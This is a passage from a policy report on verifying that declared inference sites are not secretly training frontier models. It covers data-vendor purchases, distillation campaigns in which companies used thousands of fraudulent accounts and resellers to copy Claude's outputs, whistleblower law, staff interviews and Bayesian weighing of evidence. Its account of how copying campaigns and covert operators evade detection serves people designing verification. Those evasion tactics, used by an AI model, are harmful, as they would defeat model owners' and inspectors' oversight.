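An operator's likeliest explanation for buying these tasks is testing, since developers use the same kind of task to measure finished models. Vendors do receive orders for testing, but an employee of one told Barber and Denain that orders for training are perhaps 10 to 20 times as common. An operator that only tests models can also reuse its tasks, so it should need fewer of them. Buying exclusive rights is another reason to question this explanation, because they cost four to five times as much and a company with no model to train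 gains little by keeping tasks from its competitors.

Vendors often don't know how customers use their product, so a verifier cannot rely on them alone. One founder said it would be "pretty hard to answer" whether customers were doing reinforcement learning or collecting good examples. A vendor can report the buyer's name, the subject, the number of tasks and the date, which the verifier then has to compare with the declared purpose.

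At a commercial cloud, the customers buy the data, so the cloud company's accounts may not include these purchases. The verifier can instead ask where a customer renting 30,000 chips for lawful training gets its data. A real AI developer should have suppliers or its own data team, and an invented customer would need invented suppliers too.

### Companies whose models someone is copying

Training one model on the output of another is called distillation. Developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. If they distill a better model that belongs to someone else, its owner can see the copying because every question passes through the owner's servers.

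Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three campaigns by the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, which together used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to obtain more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's model Claude. Any single request could look harmless, but Anthropic noticed large numbers of similar requests, spread over hundreds of coordinated accounts and aimed at the same few of Claude's abilities. It identified the companies from network addresses and request metadata, which in DeepSeek's case led to individual researchers.

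The volumes have grown since. In a letter to American lawmakers, described by Lawfare, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of obtaining 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June 2026. Each account averaged about 26 exchanges a day, no more than a busy office worker might make, so only a comparison across accounts would reveal the campaign. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers a longer period, from December 2025 to August 2026. Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026) draws on it to report nearly 200 million exchanges in five campaigns, 151 million of them by Alibaba.

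Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and supports restrictions on selling them chips, so it is not neutral. The American security agencies NSA, FBI and CISA made similar accusations in a September advisory that named six Chinese companies. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the agencies date the campaigns to at least late 2024 and list Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok among the models copied. Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry rejects the American accusations as having no basis in fact or law.

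The MiniMax case is the most relevant to covert training. Anthropic detected the copying before MiniMax had released the model it was training, so an outside company can discover a training project while it is still under way, without access to the developer's site. When Anthropic launched a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to that model within 24 hours. DeepSeek's requests also gave clues to its training method. In some of them, it asked Claude to grade answers against a list of criteria, which is how a developer might score attempts during reinforcement learning.

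A covert project would probably be harder to identify than the campaigns Anthropic has described. Anthropic checked the timing of MiniMax's campaign against the company's published product plans, and matched Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. A secret project would publish no plans, and its staff might be more careful. Some campaigns already went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed copying requests with those of unrelated customers. Caixin reports that Anthropic accuses Chinese developers of passing their own users' data to Claude. Questions from genuine users would lack the repetition that exposed the earlier campaigns. Nobody knows how many campaigns went undetected.

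Some lawful uses of another company's model involve large numbers of requests. A cloud provider may resell access to it, a university may compare it with other models, and a business may have the owner's permission to train a small model on its replies. All three can use accounts in their own names, so these uses don't explain thousands of coordinated accounts under false names. Whoever runs such accounts may still be breaking the owner's rules rather than a treaty.

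### Data that needs no supplier

An operator can avoid most of these witnesses by using open collections of web text, which anyone can download for free. An academic team assembled the 63 terabytes behind Apertus. A download leaves a trace at the host, but it looks the same as the traces left by researchers, students and companies. Dagher's proposed rule would leave out open datasets and environments, partly to avoid conflict with American protections for free speech.

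Stockpiles are an even simpler source. A company that trained frontier models before an agreement already holds text, ratings and tasks that it bought lawfully, and keeping them may be lawful too. The verifier could ask for an inventory when the agreement takes effect, but the company could easily make copies and leave them off the list. Old pretraining text remains mostly useful, although a model trained only on it will lack information about recent events.

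Tasks for reinforcement learning become less useful sooner. A model learns nothing from a task that it always solves or always fails, because every attempt gets the same score. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that the model solves at least 2–3% of the time, and one suggested discarding a task once the success rate reaches about 70%. Some tasks stockpiled for one model will therefore be too easy for its successor. The operator could store very hard tasks, but a task that no model can solve may be faulty, and the usual way to find out is to pay another expert to attempt it. A covert project is likely to need new tasks as it advances, so purchases made well after an agreement begins are more informative than a large collection from before.

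If a developer builds the tasks in-house, investigators have no vendor to question. Developers already do this, partly to keep their training priorities confidential, according to Barber and Denain. *The data industry is still immature*, a set of personal notes on Chinese AI developers, reports that these companies usually find it better to build their own data because outside suppliers' quality is poor, and that ByteDance and Alibaba have internal labeling teams. Investigators might therefore find few outside suppliers to question about a state project in China, although Chinese companies also buy from American suppliers.

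The operator's own models can also write text and tasks, and the traffic calculation would count this work as inference. For pretraining text, this leaves no outside witnesses. Tasks are more difficult because models find ways to satisfy a faulty grader without doing the work, and vendors check repeatedly to prevent this. People did much of that checking when Barber and Denain held their interviews, but they expected the industry to look quite different within a year. The agents that already write most of Anthropic's code could probably take over much of the checking. An operator can also copy from an open model on its own chips, so that no other company sees the requests.

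### Which purchases deserve attention

The ratings below are for a site that declares inference or science and no large training runs.

| Data | Outsiders who see it | Lawful purposes that explain it | What those purposes leave unexplained | Value as a warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public web text | Websites, network companies | Search index, academic research, permitted smaller model | Almost nothing | Very low |
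| Licensed and scanned works | Publishers, booksellers | Search, quotation in answers, library research | New rights to train on the works | Low |
| Images and video | Video platforms, photo libraries | Users' uploads, a video product | Thousands of terabytes with no related product | Moderate for video, low for images |
| Human-written examples and ratings | Labelling firms, contractors | Testing, permitted smaller model | Months of expert work on an undeclared model | High |
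| Reinforcement-learning tasks | Task vendors, contractors | Testing, a little permitted training | Repeated orders for thousands of harder tasks | High |
| Outputs of other models | The company running the model | Resale, research, copying with permission | Coordinated accounts under false names | High |

A high rating means the purchase is worth investigating when it occurs. The absence of such a purchase is weak evidence of innocence, because a well-prepared state could train on old text, tasks written by its own staff and the output of its own models. A company that lacks the staff or the stockpiled data is more likely to need outside help.

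The verifier could use these signs only if an agreement required data vendors and AI companies to report large orders and suspected copying, which their contracts probably forbid now. The verifier could then compare the dates with the cluster's other records. If a vendor delivered 5,000 new programming tasks in the same week that 30,000 "customer inference" chips became busy, the two events together would be much harder to explain than either alone.

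## Questioning staff and weighing the evidence

A delivery of training tasks in the week that 30,000 chips became busy could still be a coincidence. Site staff can often settle the question, but most don't know they have seen anything relevant. The verifier has to collect small facts from staff, check them against records, and decide how much suspicion the evidence justifies.

### Reporting programmes for deceived workers

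Ordinary whistleblower programmes rely on people who know of wrongdoing. Deceived workers don't, so the verifier has to explain what the agreement prohibits, what the operator has declared, and which facts would contradict the declaration. In the running example, the verifier could notify network staff that the operator has declared no training, and ask them to report any time thousands of servers stopped at once. The verifier should ask for dates and server names on the reporting form, not an accusation, because staff may well say nothing if they have to allege a treaty violation to report an odd log.

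Scher recommends similar briefings for AI researchers as a cheap way to strengthen other measures. The briefings would probably help technicians and accountants even more, since those staff have less reason to know the rules. But the operator can also use a list of warning signs to learn what to hide. Baker and colleagues suggest publishing some details of verification methods in general and keeping others confidential. The verifier could likewise leave a few signs off the notice and listen for them in interviews.

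Staff also need a safe way to report. Baker and colleagues point out that encrypted messaging does not help people whose employer films them or has tampered with their computers. They propose that the operator regularly send employees to a nearby office that the verifier secures. Every visit would last the same time, so that its length would not reveal who had reported something. The operator might send impostors or leave people out, so the verifier would check names against publications and social media, and test whether visitors know what their jobs require.

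At the office, an employee could use a computer supplied by the operator to read the declarations about their own work. One representative of each side would sit in the room, but neither could see the screen. The verifier would take only a fingerprint of the files, to confirm that they match the declarations it received elsewhere.

To protect trade secrets, the two sides would agree on what employees may disclose. Employees could describe a suspected violation and say where to look, but could not hand over code, data or weights. The two sides would also agree on the verifier's questions, and the operator could ask its staff afterwards whether the verifier had pressed for more. However, a dishonest operator could use those conversations to learn what the verifier suspects.

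Rewards can encourage staff to report violations. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) cites the case of three people who shared $83 million after reporting that Merrill Lynch had misused customers' funds. Baker and colleagues propose paying only for allegations that the verifier can confirm independently, to discourage invented ones. A technician who supplied repair dates that helped prove a violation could share in such a reward, but paying for every reported anomaly would overwhelm the verifier with reports.

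### What whistleblower law covers

The MIRI draft would protect employees, contractors, suppliers, officials and their families if they make a good-faith report of a violation or a false declaration. It would void any confidentiality agreement that prevented such a report, and require governments to offer asylum. Scher and colleagues included these terms because nothing in the nuclear non-proliferation treaty or its inspection system protects informants from their own governments. They did not include payment, which a state might see as bribing its citizens to betray it.

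Existing law is much narrower. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, California's SB 53 protects any employee who reports a violation of the law itself, but it protects reports of a catastrophic risk that breaks no law only if they come from "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises that definition as too narrow. The definition probably leaves out scheduler administrators and accountants. A bill analysis from the California Legislature also lists the removal of contractors from the protections, and many people who repair data centres are contractors.

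The statute, as published by Counsel Stack, protects covered employees' reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate, but it does not mention international inspectors. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) adds that employers must notify all staff of their rights every year and give covered employees an anonymous internal channel. If the company's leaders are behind the secret training, a report through that channel would alert them.

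*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reported in August that the United States had no federal whistleblower law for AI workers. A bill by Senator Chuck Grassley would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger even if nobody had broken a law, and a version attached to the annual defence bill would also cover contractors. According to the same source, most states protect only reports of illegal conduct, but New York is an exception. In September, New York's attorney general invited AI workers to report dangerous practices, anonymously if they wished (*New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices*, 2026).

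The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Latvijas Banka's *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act* explains that people with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models can report anonymously and attach documents. The authorities have three months, or six in exceptional cases, to tell the whistleblower what they are doing about the report, and a 97-day training run could be almost over by the three-month deadline.

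An AI agreement would need new national laws to make a breach of the agreement reportable, add the verifier to the list of permitted recipients of reports, and protect anyone who truthfully reports that a declaration does not match their own work. Whistleblower laws usually require a reasonable belief that something dangerous or illegal is happening, and a deceived worker may not have one.

### Interviews

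Most deceived workers will never file a report, so the verifier also has to question staff. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at a facility, and nuclear inspectors can interview operators on some visits. Scher and Thiergart recommend interviewing staff in neutral settings with guarantees of safety. The MIRI draft would let a researcher's home state oversee interviews to prevent misconduct, but a worker will probably speak less freely in front of an official whose government may be running the secret project.

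The verifier should choose staff from several roles and ask each about facts they know from their own work. Suppose the operator in the running example says the 30,000 chips in one hall were idle throughout July.

| Person | Question | Answer | Record to compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technician | Which repairs in July could not wait until morning? | Nearly all of those in that hall | Repair tickets |
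| Salesperson | Which large orders did you turn down? | One for 5,000 chips, because none were free | Emails to the customer |
| Accountant | What happened to the electricity bill? | It did not fall | The supplier's invoices |

All three are telling the truth and may believe that the company only runs inference, but their answers are inconsistent with the hall's chips being idle.

A lie detector would have cleared all three. Scher suggests research into lie detection as an extra layer of screening, but notes that scientists have not shown polygraphs to be reliable for this. Baker and colleagues advise against developing better lie detectors because governments could abuse them. Even a perfect one would catch only people who know about the covert training, because a deceived worker who says "we don't train models here" believes it. The verifier should look for answers that contradict one another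 or the records.

Even honest people misremember, so a few contradictions are normal. The interviewer can estimate how many to expect by including questions the verifier can already answer. It also helps to record each person's account before showing them the declaration or mentioning a suspicion, so that neither influences the answers.

Choosing interviewees by role should work better than choosing them at random, which wastes many of the interviews. Of the 21 people the Swiss police questioned in the Crypto AG inquiry, only two could describe any manipulation. If the same share of a data centre's staff could contradict its cover story, ten random interviews would miss all of them 37% of the time, and thirty would miss them 5% of the time.

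### Combining two pieces of evidence

Suppose 1% of declared inference sites are used for covert training, and power meters flag 95% of those sites and 1% of the rest. Out of 10,000 sites, the meters would flag 95 of the 100 used for covert training and 99 of the other 9,900. A flagged site therefore has a 95 in 194 chance, or about 49%, of being used for covert training.

Then a technician at a flagged site reports that repairs in one hall can never wait. Suppose 50% of cheating sites would produce such a report, compared with 10% of honest ones, so that the report is five times likelier under cheating. If it is independent of the alarm, the verifier can multiply the odds:

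(1 ÷ 99) × 95 × 5 ≈ 4.8 to 1, or about 83%.

The multiplication is wrong if one innocent cause can produce both signs. An honest company might lend a hall to a physics team whose simulation runs thousands of chips in sync. The simulation could set off the power alarm, and repairs would also be urgent because a single broken server would stop the simulation. Many of the honest sites that set off the alarm would then also produce the technician's report.

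| Flagged honest sites that also produce the report | How much likelier the report is under cheating | Chance that the site is cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 5 times | 83% |
| 25% | 2 times | 66% |
| 40% | 1.25 times | 55% |
| 50% | No likelier | 49% |

In the last row, the report adds nothing to the alarm. Wasil and colleagues compare imperfect methods to slices of Swiss cheese, in which one slice covers the holes in another. That works only if the holes are in different places, so five employees who discussed the same rumour should count as roughly one report. Before adding up the evidence, the verifier should ask what innocent event could explain all of it, and then look for something that event would not cause. A physics simulation, for example, would not explain an order for thousands of reinforcement-learning tasks.

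If staff at a flagged site had a safe chance to report cheating and nobody did, that would be weak evidence against cheating. On the same figures, it would lower the chance of cheating from 49% to about 35%.

The 1% starting estimate is the least well-supported number, because nobody has a record of how often operators cheat. After both the alarm and an independent report, a government that started at 0.1% would put the chance of cheating at 32%, while one that started at 10% would put it at 98%. Rival governments are likely to disagree by at least that much, so they would do better to agree in advance which kinds of evidence trigger which response than to argue about probabilities afterwards.

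### Responding to an ambiguous finding

At 49% or even 83%, the verifier has good reason to investigate but not to announce a violation. Baker and colleagues describe a series of increasingly serious responses, and the MIRI draft adds challenge inspections.

| Response | What it involves | Cost to an honest operator |
|---|---|---|
| Request for explanation | Written questions, or a meeting of a standing commission | Staff time |
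| Focused investigation | More interviews, samples and measurements in one hall | Disruption |
| More intrusive checks | Tests that reveal more, and eventually inspectors reading code | Exposure of trade secrets |
| Challenge inspection | A visit at short notice | The same, plus publicity |
| Precautionary pause | Some or all chips switched off during the inquiry | Up to $4.8 million a day in the running example, at $2 per GPU-hour |

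A pause is an emergency measure, but the verifier could also use it earlier if the danger seemed imminent. Baker and colleagues add that the parties could impose partial penalties, so that an operator could not benefit from a long series of violations that were each too ambiguous to punish.

Under the MIRI draft, the accused government must acknowledge a concern within 36 hours and answer it within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. That is still slow, because the secret chips in the running example could complete five runs of 10^24 FLOP in that time. Asking also alerts the operator, so the verifier should first secure copies or fingerprints of the job, power and storage records.

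If the answer is unsatisfactory, a government can request a challenge inspection. The draft's Executive Council has to approve it by consensus, after which the inspected country has 24 hours to open the site. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. That would prevent an operator from removing 30,000 chips, but the operator could still stop the run and erase the files. Inspectors would then depend on the evidence they had gathered earlier. Better records would also have helped the visitors to Biopreparat's cleaned laboratories.

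Requiring consensus is a more basic weakness, because an accused government with a seat on the council could block the inspection. Scher notes that no state has ever used the equivalent right to request an inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The draft also limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in each country. With a 1% false-alarm rate, one round of checks on 2,000 compliant sites would produce about 20 false alarms, enough to use up a country's yearly limit, so steps short of a challenge inspection have to resolve most of them.

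### Legitimate secrecy and false accusations

An honest operator may refuse to open a hall because it holds an unreleased model, patients' records or a government's classified work, so the refusal matters less than whether the operator offers another way to answer the question. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with tests that return only a yes or no, then letting the operator's own employees examine more of its records, and letting outsiders do so only later. They warn that even a few kilobytes of output could reveal an algorithm. An operator that rejects all these options is harder to excuse. Nuclear inspectors can presume that a refusal to cooperate points to a violation, and an AI agreement could make the refusal itself a breach.

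If the verifier accused every site with an 83% chance of cheating, about one accusation in six would be false. A falsely accused company could lose customers and secrets. Its government might conclude that the inspections were a cover for spying and stop cooperating. Scher also warns that governments could misuse verification for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

Staff who report something can suffer even when the finding is correct. If only three people could have seen the server stoppages, the operator will know whom to suspect when the verifier asks about the stoppages. The verifier should first try to find the same fact in a record, or interview enough people that any of them could have been the source.

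### Ready to use, but unmeasured

One reason to rely on staff is that a verifier could begin almost at once. Scher and Thiergart rate whistleblower programmes and interviews as highly feasible within a year, and Baker and colleagues call whistleblower programmes "implementation-ready", which most of the technical methods are not. Evidence from staff would also help protect the technical methods, because someone would have to tamper with a meter or falsify a log, and that person or a colleague could reveal it.

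Nobody knows how strong that evidence would be against an operator that chose its few accomplices for their loyalty. The SEC has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010, but that figure does not show how many frauds went unreported. The SEC also works in a country whose government wants the reports. For deceived workers, there is not even a record of successes, and the factor of five in the example above is an assumption.

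Governments could measure the factor assumed here to be five. Wasil and colleagues call for exercises in which a team tries to defeat a verification system. A cooperative data centre could tell its staff that an exercise might take place during the year, then run a harmless training job in one hall under a cover story. Comparing the number of reports from that hall with the number from similar halls where nothing had changed would give a measured factor. This factor would probably be too high for a hostile state, where staff may fear prison for speaking to an inspector.
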